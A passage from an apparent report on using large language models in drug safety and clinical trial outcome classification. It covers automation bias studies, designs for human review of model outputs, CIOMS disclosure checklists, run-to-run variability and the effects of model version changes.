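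Lopez and colleagues also tested whether showing the model similar cases already scored by experts would help. In 60 pairs, the model's agreement with the experts rose from 65% to 83% on the question about other causes and from 18% to 100% on the question about objective evidence. The examples may have helped, but this comparison can't establish that. The researchers had chosen pairs where the first answer disagreed with the experts on at least one question, so some improvement was likely on any second attempt. They also couldn't confirm from their saved files that the later scores were the model's original outputs.

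A more fundamental problem with testing any such tool is that world experts may disagree on whether the evidence shows a causal link, and on when it first became strong enough, as Noren points out in the Drug Safety Matters interview. High agreement with one team of experts may therefore only mean that the tool reproduces their conventions. Noren still hopes that generative models will help with questions that older methods could not resolve, such as how soon after a dose a given reaction should appear.

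### Guardrails and summaries

LLMs can also add facts that no reporter supplied. In *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2025) built checks for an LLM that turns side effect reports into readable text. The checks reject documents that don't belong in the system, catch incorrect drug and event terms, and show where the output is uncertain.

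Automated checks on terms suit drug safety because some errors should never happen. If the source names azathioprine and the LLM's output names azithromycin, an antibiotic, ordinary software can detect the mismatch without any insight into how the LLM works. But checking terms doesn't verify how they relate. "The pancreatitis resolved after she stopped the tablet" and "the pancreatitis resolved after she stopped azathioprine" could both pass, although they point to different causes.

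Summaries of many reports are harder to check, because an omission leaves no visible error in the text. CIOMS describes a tool that one organisation uses to search and summarise hundreds of thousands of safety documents. Users compared its answers with the sources and found them accurate, but the organisation collected no formal measurements. An assessor who relied on its summary of the 12 pancreatitis cases would have no estimate of how often the tool omits a case.

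An LLM can instead help the assessor retrieve the cases herself. In another test that CIOMS reports, GPT-4 turned plain-language questions into database queries. When the model had just the database's structure, 8% of the queries were correct, compared with 78% when it also had a document explaining the company's terms. A colleague who knows the query language could inspect each query for errors before running it.

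### What regulators run themselves

In 2022 Ball and Dal Pan wrote that the FDA's working systems could extract key details such as a patient's age from narratives, and that staff were still integrating more complex tools. They concluded that no algorithm was good enough to assess reports without human review. By mid-2025 the FDA was running its duplicate removal system on all incoming reports, and assessors could review the results in InfoViP. CIOMS cites Elsa, the FDA's generative AI assistant, as an example of regulators exploring the technology.

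National agencies around the world contribute to the database of Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which isn't itself a regulator. The database held 42 million reports at the time of Noren's interview. The centre uses vigiMatch to find duplicates and vigiRank to help prioritise possible signals, based on the quality and geographic spread of reports as well as their number. Noren says the centre has so far avoided automating detailed judgements about whether a medicine caused an event.

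EMA screens its database, EudraVigilance, with the reporting odds ratio. At an EMA meeting on EudraVigilance in November 2025, the agency's Julie Durand presented the draft CIOMS advice. Her slides, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025), recommend paying special attention to the rarity of signals and duplicates when testing tools. Developers who can't explain how a model reaches its results should acknowledge and discuss this.

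## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

With most of the tools described so far, a person checks at least some of the output. Reviewers accept some wrong outputs and change some correct ones. Whether their work improves the data depends on how often they make each mistake and how accurate the tool was.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a tool classifies admissions for the heart failure trial and gets a share e of them wrong. A physician checks every classification. She corrects a share c of the errors, but wrongly overturns a share w of the correct classifications. The share of wrong classifications left in the data is

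remaining error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the errors she missed and the second is the errors she introduced. If she catches half of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct classifications, the results per 1,000 admissions are:

| Tool's errors | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 12 |

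Her review removes a quarter of the first tool's errors and more than doubles the third's. It helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w, which is the same as

e > w / (w + c)

Here the break-even error rate is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%.

This calculation assumes that she reviews every output and replaces every error she spots with the right answer. Spotting a wrong yes or no is enough to correct it, but she would still have to find the right date after spotting a wrong one. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error did five times as much damage as a wrong correction, the break-even rate would fall to 0.4%, and reviewing even the third tool would be worthwhile.

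The least realistic assumption is that c and w stay the same as the tool improves. A better tool makes fewer easy mistakes, and people may struggle with the harder ones that remain. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* compared an LLM platform with expert reviewers on a systematic review. The experts disagreed with each other on 21% of the abstracts the platform screened wrongly and 61% of the data items it extracted wrongly.

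Reviews differ on how often people and AI do better together. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that the combination outperforms both people alone and AI alone, but they did not pool any results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone less often than expected.

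### How often people accept wrong outputs

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found in *Automation bias: a systematic review* that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they proposed measuring automation bias by counting cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the software's wrong answer, which leaves out mistakes people would have made anyway.

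In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 US clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, much as a committee would for the breathless participant. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

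*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
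|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect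 on those who did was probably larger.

Other studies have found less bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine asked online workers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that resembled their own. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in a real clinic had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. But the trial did not plant errors, so it could not measure how often doctors would catch them.

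The experiments with planted errors described above all tested clinicians making diagnoses. Their results probably also apply to a committee physician who classifies an admission from a file, because that task is close to diagnosis. They are a weaker guide to how well staff check a laboratory value against a protocol, which takes less judgement. CIOMS notes that there is little experience in drug safety of testing people and AI as a team.

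### Experiments on research tasks

The best recent study of chart review is small but encouraging. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) asked two residents, a fellow and a medical student to fill in a research database on patients with bowel disease. Each entered data for ten patients by hand and for ten by correcting an LLM's output. For every value, the screen showed the notes the LLM had used, and one click opened the full note with the relevant text highlighted.

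Accuracy was 68% by hand and 89% with the LLM, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The gains were largest for facts scattered across several notes. The reference was a clinician's labels, which are open to dispute because independent raters agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

It is harder to tell how much the reviewers improved on the model, because the user study covered a different selection of variables from the test of the model alone. In that test, the model averaged 69.3% across 12 variables, counting three as zero because it returned nothing usable for them. It averaged 92% on the other nine. The reviewers may therefore have corrected most of the model's errors or hardly improved on it at all.

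The randomised comparison from Winship Cancer Institute is clearer on this point, because people working with AI were more accurate than either alone.

The time saved by AI assistance varies between studies. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 questions about patients' heart failure, with or without an LLM summary. They took 9.5 minutes with the summary and 10.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised crossover trial, an LLM cut the time for extracting data from papers by about 23%, but this was not statistically significant. Every answer was correct in both conditions, so the trial could not measure how well people catch errors. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*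 reports that AI help raised recall by 71% in choosing relevant studies and cut the time by 44%, but only two people took part.

Reviewing an LLM's suggestions can also change the human labels that researchers use to judge it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 online workers labelled the themes in community conversations, some of them about health and vaccines. Workers who saw labels suggested by an LLM were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the LLM's. When the researchers used those labels as the correct answers, the LLM's measured performance rose significantly.

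Themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation than a kidney result, but deciding whether an admission was "for" heart failure also takes some interpretation. If physicians see a tool's output before they classify cases, a sponsor that tests the tool against their classifications will overestimate its accuracy. Inato's test on real patients has this weakness because staff confirmed or corrected the tool's answers.

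### Rare errors and missing facts

The diagnostic experiments used AI systems that were wrong on 30% to 50% of the test cases. A system in routine use should be wrong far less often, which makes each error harder to catch. CIOMS warns of this "low prevalence effect", which psychologists first measured in visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

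In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when they saw cancer less often. The researchers added mammograms with known results to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% in a separate session where half the mammograms showed cancer.

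People also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, so both c and w should fall as a tool improves. Suppose the tool makes 5 errors per 1,000, and the committee physician catches only 35% of them but wrongly overturns only 0.2% of correct classifications. After her review there would be about 5.2 errors per 1,000, so she would have spent her time with almost no effect on the error rate.

Omissions are a separate difficulty because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the screen. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a large reduction, but the tool made many visible errors, and the review also found that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

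*One note in three* (2026) cites a software vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the errors, or the software may have applied a stricter standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), changing the standard raised the share of notes with something reportable from 27.8% to 96.5%. A sponsor therefore has to define what counts as an error before it can measure how many its reviewers catch.

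### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

Jabbour and colleagues also tested explanations by showing some clinicians heat maps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model. For the biased model, these often highlighted irrelevant areas, which a careful reader could have taken as a warning. Clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps still scored 9.1 percentage points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 11.3 points below for those who saw only its predictions. The difference was not statistically significant.

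Written explanations may make people less critical. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

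Links to sources have a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with citations, rated whether each citation supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

| Situation | Response | If the physician thought a citation supported the LLM | If not |
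|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, LLM right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, LLM wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians accepted the LLM's answer more often when its citation seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers did not randomise the citations, so something else may explain part of the difference. For example, physicians who were already unsure of their own answers may have been readier to see a citation as supportive.

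The published counts also allow a test of the formula. The LLM alone got about 644 of the 736 decisions right, an error rate of 12.5%. Physicians ended up with the right answer in about 34% of the cases it got wrong, and with a wrong answer in about 10% of those it got right. That leaves an error rate of 0.125 × 0.66 + 0.875 × 0.10, or about 17%. Physicians did better with the LLM than without it, but their final answers were less accurate than the LLM's own. At those rates, their involvement would have reduced errors only if the LLM had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

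A sponsor should therefore compare the reviewed output with the tool alone as well as with people alone. A vendor could truthfully advertise the rise from 70.8% to 82.6% without mentioning that the tool alone scored 87.5%. This result doesn't mean a trial should drop its physicians, because LLMs do especially well on exam-style questions like these, and hospital files are longer and messier.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports a finding that helps to reconcile these results. In research on AI-assisted decisions, explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but otherwise could increase it. If a screening tool quotes a kidney result with its date, staff can compare the number with the protocol in seconds. But to check a fluent explanation of why an admission was due to heart failure, a physician has to read most of the file,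 and may accept the explanation instead. Neuse and colleagues' reviewers mostly had the easier kind of task, which may be why the source links seemed to work well. Their study had no group without the links, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Comparing ways to organise review

Sponsors can organise review in several ways, and each detects different failures. The times below are rough estimates for 1,000 records, based on Neuse and colleagues' medians of 9.4 minutes to read a record unaided and 3.6 minutes to check an output. A heart failure file may take much longer.

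| Design | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every record before seeing the output | Single errors, including omissions | Cases that mislead both the person and the tool | 157 hours, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Check every output | Visible errors | Plausible errors and omissions | 60 hours |
| Judge a random 100 records unaided | The overall error rate | Rare errors, and all errors outside the sample | 16 hours |
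| Check the 160 least certain outputs | Errors the tool made with low confidence | Confident errors | 10 hours |
| Plant 50 known errors | Reviewers who miss too much | Nothing about the tool itself | 3 hours, plus preparation |
| Have a second model check every output | Errors that only one model makes | Errors both make, and many omissions | Depends on the number of disagreements |
| Review trends across hundreds of outputs | Errors concentrated in one site, period or group | Errors spread evenly | A few hours of analysis |

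Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's output make their initial decision without its influence. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the LLM was wrong. The evidence on order is also mixed. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion, and the meta-analysis of 52 studies favoured considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment over a sequential hand-off.

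When reviewers judge a case before seeing the tool's output, they also leave an independent answer that a statistician can use to measure the tool's errors. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of labelled text, people saw the LLM's labels only after recording their own. In several cases, the LLM had found examples that they had overlooked.

**Random sampling** takes much less work but corrects few errors. *Dementia-R1* (2026) reports an audit of 600 clinical notes from which an LLM had extracted memory and dementia scores. The audit found 11 errors, three of them invented values, for an error rate of 1.8% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 3%). At that rate, 10,000 notes would contain about 180 errors, and the audit would have fixed 11 of them. Having the physician in the first example check all 10,000 would not have improved the data, however, because 1.8% is just below her break-even rate.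 The paper describes the errors as random rather than systematic, which is difficult to establish from 11 cases.

CIOMS suggests reviewing a large share of outputs at first and reducing that share as evidence of good performance builds up. It also recommends that samples taken after an update focus on what changed.

Sending uncertain cases to people is the approach best supported by actual research data. In DELIVER, reviewing 16% of cases would have removed almost half of the disagreements with the committee. The sponsor still has to check a sample of the cases the tool was confident about to find its mistakes there.

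Planting known errors measures the reviewer's catch rate directly. If a physician catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate, c, is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 72%. If she also found 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total, so about 8 are still in the data. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help her stay alert. Airport security does the same by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

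The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cautions that artificial errors are cleaner than real ones, and the detection and false alarm rates it reports both rose steeply on real notes. CIOMS recommends planting false outputs in a training environment. This avoids the risk of leaving one in the trial's data, but reviewers may be more careful when they know they are in training.

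**A second model** can check every output without fatigue, but it may miss many errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted about 60 errors in a table of data from ten publications and had an LLM check it. The LLM caught two errors and missed all 40 cells in which rows or columns had been swapped. It also cited page numbers as the source of wrong entries. Newer models may do better, and a sponsor can run the same test on any checker before relying on it.

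Two models can also fail on the same item. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* used GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 to extract data from orthopaedic studies. At least one model was fully correct in over 90% of fields for simpler topics, but in only about 84% for patients' characteristics and surgical details. Neither model was fully correct in the remaining 16% or so, mostly because of missing details, so a reviewer choosing between their answers would have had no fully correct option.

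The best evidence that a second model can help reviewers comes from diagnosis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians who saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light helped by directing the physicians' attention rather than replacing them, but it may account for only part of the gain because the trial tested the two additions together.

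**Reviewing trends** can reveal errors that look reasonable one at a time, as in the factory case from Pharmaceutical Online. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it underrated problems at a packaging site because the reports there lacked words such as "sterile". In the heart failure trial, suppose the tool counts 30% of admissions as heart failure overall but only 12 of 100 at one hospital. Chance would produce a count that low less than one time in a thousand. But the hospital may admit different patients, so someone has to read a sample of its files to check whether the tool is wrong. Trends also take months to appear, and by then the errors are already in the data.

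The Duke Clinical Research Institute brief, which came out of a January 2026 meeting of regulators, companies and researchers, proposes matching the level of checking to the risk, with light checks for drafting and summarising documents, focused validation for tools that inform how a trial runs, and rigorous validation for tools that affect outcomes or conclusions about cause and effect. It warns that treating every tool as high-risk delays useful ones. It also suggests "supervisory" AI agents that watch for declining performance and alert people, but acknowledges that these may make the system more fragile and need research themselves.

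The brief understates the risk of using LLMs to screen health records for recruitment. It groups this screening with the low-risk tools on the grounds that it doesn't alter a trial's outcomes or causal conclusions. That is reasonable for a randomised trial, but in a study of existing records, an LLM that misses eligible patients unevenly can make a useless drug look effective.

No single design catches every failure, but several are quick enough to use together. The heart failure trial could send uncertain admissions to the committee, have physicians judge a random sample from each arm without seeing the tool's output, and compare the tool's results by hospital every few months. With the samples above, this would take about 40 hours for 1,000 records, less than checking every output. It would also detect confident errors and differences between the arms that a physician checking one case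 at a time could miss.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need to be able to do the task without the tool. Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, although even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the tool's suggestion was wrong. The trial in Pakistan found that general training in AI is not enough. CIOMS recommends teaching staff where a particular tool is known to be weak. It also reminds them that an unexpected output may be correct, since reviewers can distrust a tool too much.

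Review time is easy to promise and check. A physician with an hour to review 40 records has 90 seconds for each, well under the 3.6 minutes that Neuse and colleagues' reviewers took. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, studies disagree on whether time pressure increases automation bias. But even without that bias, a reviewer can't read a long file in 90 seconds, so she can only judge whether the output sounds right.

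Reviewers need the whole source record, preferably one click away from the AI tool's output, because they cannot find what the tool left out if they see only the passages it selected.

A reviewer has authority if she can overrule the tool and her decision stands. The agreed workflow for AIM-NASH limits this, because a pathologist whose score is within one point of the tool's must accept the tool's score. The tool's consistency may justify that rule, but a sponsor who follows it shouldn't describe the pathologist as an independent check. A busy reviewer also has an incentive to accept an output if accepting it takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the interface and with how accountable people are, and a sponsor controls both.

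Someone also has to monitor the reviewers, as draft Annex 22 would require in factories. Suppose most committee physicians overturn 3% of the tool's classifications, but one has overturned none of her last 200. If her cases were similar and she overturned classifications at the same rate, the chance of this would be about 0.2%, so she may have stopped checking. An unusually high rate is worth investigating too. In either case, the sponsor can have a colleague judge some of the same records without seeing the tool's output or the reviewer's decisions. Giving the reviewer a few of her old cases without telling her they are repeats would show whether she still classifies them the same way.

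## What can be disclosed about a model and its versions

An inspector who reviews a trial three years later needs to know which version of an LLM produced a classification, because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. A committee physician can check the classification against the patient's file without knowing the version. The information a sponsor cannot disclose is mostly about how the model was built. Sponsors can always report how well it performs, though many published studies omit even basic details.

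### Four kinds of disclosure for four kinds of tool

A sponsor can disclose that it used AI, how developers built the model, how well the model does the task, and why it gave a particular output. How much of this the sponsor can disclose depends on the tool. Anyone can download an open-weight LLM and run it on their own computers. With a commercial LLM, users send text to the provider over the internet, and the provider keeps the weights.

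| | Rule set | Classifier trained in-house | Open-weight LLM | Commercial LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That AI was used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How developers built it | The full rule | Design, weights and a description of the training records | Design, weights and exact version, but often little on training data | What the provider publishes, plus the user's prompt and settings |
| How well it performs | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable, for the version tested |
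| Why it gave one output | Exactly | Exactly if the model is small, otherwise approximately | Partly, through tests on the input and the weights | Partly, through tests on the input only |

Disclosing the use of AI takes little effort, but a single sentence in the protocol isn't enough. CIOMS wants people to know which pieces of data AI produced, because a safety assessor may give a software-generated narrative different weight from a patient's own words. Also, if a trial's dataset doesn't mark the outcomes that an LLM extracted, a developer may later treat them as correct answers when training or testing another model.

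Niklas Noren argues in Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2* that organisations with less transparency about a model may have to compensate with more transparency about the model's performance. Performance matters even for a rule that anyone can read, because a rule that looks sensible may still miss most of the events it is meant to find, as the heart failure code I50 did in Manchester.

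### The CIOMS checklists, applied to one LLM

CIOMS provides the most complete checklist, with ten entries on the model and eight on its performance. Suppose a hospital uses a commercial LLM to classify admissions in the heart failure trial.

| Entry on the model | What the hospital can write | Can it complete the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Classify reported admissions as heart failure or not | Yes |
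| Human-computer interaction | Physicians review uncertain cases and a random sample | Yes |
| Model architecture | An LLM of undisclosed size and design | **No** |
| Model parameters | The full prompt, but not the weights | **Only the prompt** |
| Explainability | How LLMs work in general, and that nobody can fully trace one output | Yes, by admitting the gap |
| Training set | Unknown | **No** |
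| Standard AI components | Provider, model name and dates of access | **Only if the provider reveals the exact version** |
| Acceptable inputs | Discharge letters, X-ray reports, blood tests and drug charts | Yes |
| Types of output | Yes or no, a confidence score and a quotation | Yes |
| Known limitations | Failures in the hospital's own tests and any the provider publishes | **Partly** |

CIOMS words the entry on training data for components that developers trained specially for the task, so a hospital that only wrote a prompt could answer "none", although "unknown" would be more informative. With an open-weight LLM, the hospital could complete the entries on architecture, parameters and version, but often not the one on training data.

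| Entry on performance | Example for the heart failure trial |
|---|---|
| Scope of evaluation | 800 participants from all the trial's hospitals |
| Sampling | Random, 400 from each arm |
| Reference standard | The committee's written definition of a heart failure admission |
| Human input | Two cardiologists who had not seen the LLM's output, and how often they agreed |
| Summary metrics | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value at the cut-off in use |
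| Benchmarks | The I50 rule and a single physician on the same records |
| Subsets and sensitivity analyses | Results by hospital, language and trial arm |
| Qualitative review | Examples of correct answers, missed events and false alarms |

The hospital can complete all eight of these entries without the provider's cooperation, so a blank entry means the hospital hasn't done the work or hasn't reported it. Secrecy about training data does weaken evidence from public test sets, because a commercial LLM may have been trained on the answers. The hospital can't check this, so its own unpublished records are a safer test.

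### Trade secrets, privacy and open weights

CIOMS accepts that publishing a model's weights and code isn't always feasible, because of intellectual property, competition or the complexity of large models. It adds that the raw weights wouldn't help many readers, who may learn more from the reasons for the model's design. That is true of a physician on a committee, but a researcher who wants to repeat the analysis needs the weights or lasting access to the same model.

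Patient privacy limits disclosure even when there are no commercial secrets to protect. Another team can't fully reproduce a test without the test records, which are patients' notes. Sending notes to a commercial LLM also exposes them to the provider. Noren advises checking the security of the connection and whether the contract lets the provider use the data for its own purposes. He also mentions a risk, so far mainly theoretical, that a model trained on personal data could reproduce it. A hospital that trained an LLM on its own notes would therefore have a reason to keep the weights private.

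Running an open-weight LLM inside the hospital keeps notes on site and lets staff decide when to change versions. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, say that open models are easier to audit and control locally, while commercial ones are better at complex reasoning and at following required output formats.

For simple extraction, choosing an open-weight model over a commercial one may reduce accuracy little or not at all. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, put ten yes-or-no questions to 12 LLMs about notes from 100 lung patients. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy, 97.5%, though it was newer than the commercial models in the comparison. Two open models were less accurate, at 88% to 91%, when they had to choose among several types of lung disease.

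### Identical runs, different answers

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* defines repeatability as consistency of answers under identical conditions and reproducibility as consistency when conditions change. LLMs can fall short on both.

Chen and colleagues ran every question ten times. Models with the temperature set to 0 gave nearly the same answers each time. For the reasoning models, which ran at a fixed temperature of 1, agreement ranged from 93% to 100%. However, repeatability does not indicate accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo was highly repeatable but right only 70% of the time, and the most accurate models were among the more variable ones.

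Results elsewhere depend on the task and on what researchers count as agreement.

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on lung clinic notes | Runs matching the most common answer | Close to 100% at temperature 0; 93% to 100% for reasoning models |
| Labelling clinical cues before knee replacement | Same label in two runs | 95.1% to 96.6% |
| Annotating biomedical data | Share of all annotations from two runs that appeared in both | 78% to 91% |
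| Extracting outcome data from published studies, older LLMs | Consistent output between sessions | 45% to 66% |

The knee replacement figures come from *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, which warns that average scores can stay similar while individual labels change. The same caution applies to *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, in which Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026) ran an open-weight LLM three times on 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports. Its accuracy on each variable barely changed between runs, but it could still have made different errors each time.

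*Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers*, the source of the annotation figures, explains that results can vary even when the version, prompt, temperature and random seed are fixed, because the provider may route requests differently or process them in different batches. Some of the variation also came from live web pages, and using a trial's stored records would avoid that source of variation. The last row, from *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, covers models that providers have long since replaced. The same models were more consistent, at 76% to 91%, on background facts about each study.

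Run-to-run variation also lets a sponsor choose the run with the most favourable result. Suppose a trial has 1,000 admissions to classify, and the LLM on average counts 100 as heart failure in the placebo group and 70 in the tablet group. Any two runs disagree on 40 admissions, with changes equally likely in either direction. A sponsor that ran the LLM ten times and kept the most favourable run would typically report a difference of about 37 events instead of 30. The protocol should therefore fix the number of runs, and how to combine them, before anyone sees the results by treatment group.

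### When the provider changes the model

A heart failure trial can last longer than a commercial LLM remains available. Providers also update models without changing their names, and *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* notes that users can't always see these updates.

A newer version of a model can do worse at a given task. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 91.3% of the true "yes" answers, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 79.6%. Accuracy fell much less, from 95.5% to 92.0%, because most of the correct answers were "no". The researchers suspect that newer training had made the model worse at following the instruction to answer only yes or no. They had also refined the prompts on GPT-4o, so the newer Claude model might have matched the older one with a prompt written for it.

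A drop of that size could create a false result. Suppose researchers compare heart failure admissions in the year before the tablet went on sale with those in the year after, and each year truly had 1,000. If the hospital changed models between the two years, the tool would find 913 in the first and 796 in the second, ignoring false alarms. A tablet that had no effect would then seem to have cut admissions by 13%. A randomised trial is better protected because a model change affects both arms, as long as the hospital processes both arms' records on the same dates.

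Tests outside medicine suggest that version changes matter most when the task calls for judgement. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), LLMs rated research papers for acceptance. Changing the prompt or the software around a model moved its acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between older and newer versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions on essay scoring and found that agreement with human scores changed in four of five updates, improving in some and worsening in others.

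Even a dated version name may not guarantee a fixed model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how one LLM's evaluations influence other AI agents. Using the same dated version of GPT-4o, it found a strong effect in May 2026 but none in any of eight repeats in June. The paper infers that the provider updated the model without announcing it. This is only one case, and a change in the provider's serving software might also explain the difference. The user could not have prevented either change.

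### Checking a new version

Some changes need little more than a quick check. CIOMS suggests keeping a set of inputs with known answers and running it after every change. This will catch a broken prompt or a missing field. But a new version of a model that classifies trial outcomes needs a proper comparison with the old one, on a sample that includes enough events.

| Events in the sample | Old version finds | New version finds | Lost | Gained | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
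|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 (92%) | 40 (80%) | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 150 | 138 (92%) | 120 (80%) | 21 | 3 | Under 0.1% |

With 50 events, a hospital could easily dismiss a serious loss of sensitivity as chance. It also can't save effort by checking only the cases that look risky. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found in coding tests that no single indicator reliably predicted which items a model would do worse on after an update.

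If the hospital has stored the old outputs, it can run the new version on all 1,000 past admissions and have physicians read only those where the two versions differ. Suppose 40 differ, and physicians who don't know which version gave which answer agree with the old one on 28 and the new one on 12. The new version makes 16 more errors than the old one per 1,000 admissions. The hospital can do this even after the provider has withdrawn the old model. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, so the hospital still needs a labelled random sample to estimate sensitivity.

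Labels made for an old version can only partly be reused for a new one. If physicians labelled only the cases that the old version flagged, those labels measure that version's predictive value, and CIOMS advises extending or replacing the set when the model changes. Labels from a random sample of all participants can be reused, provided nobody has used them to adjust the new prompt.

A sponsor can plan for all this. CIOMS points to a scheme that regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain described for medical device software. Under it, the developer states which changes it expects to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and what the benefits and risks are. For the heart failure trial, the plan could be that if the provider retires the model, the hospital will reclassify every admission with the replacement, so that all the outcomes come from one version. The hospital would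 do this before anyone sees the treatment assignments.

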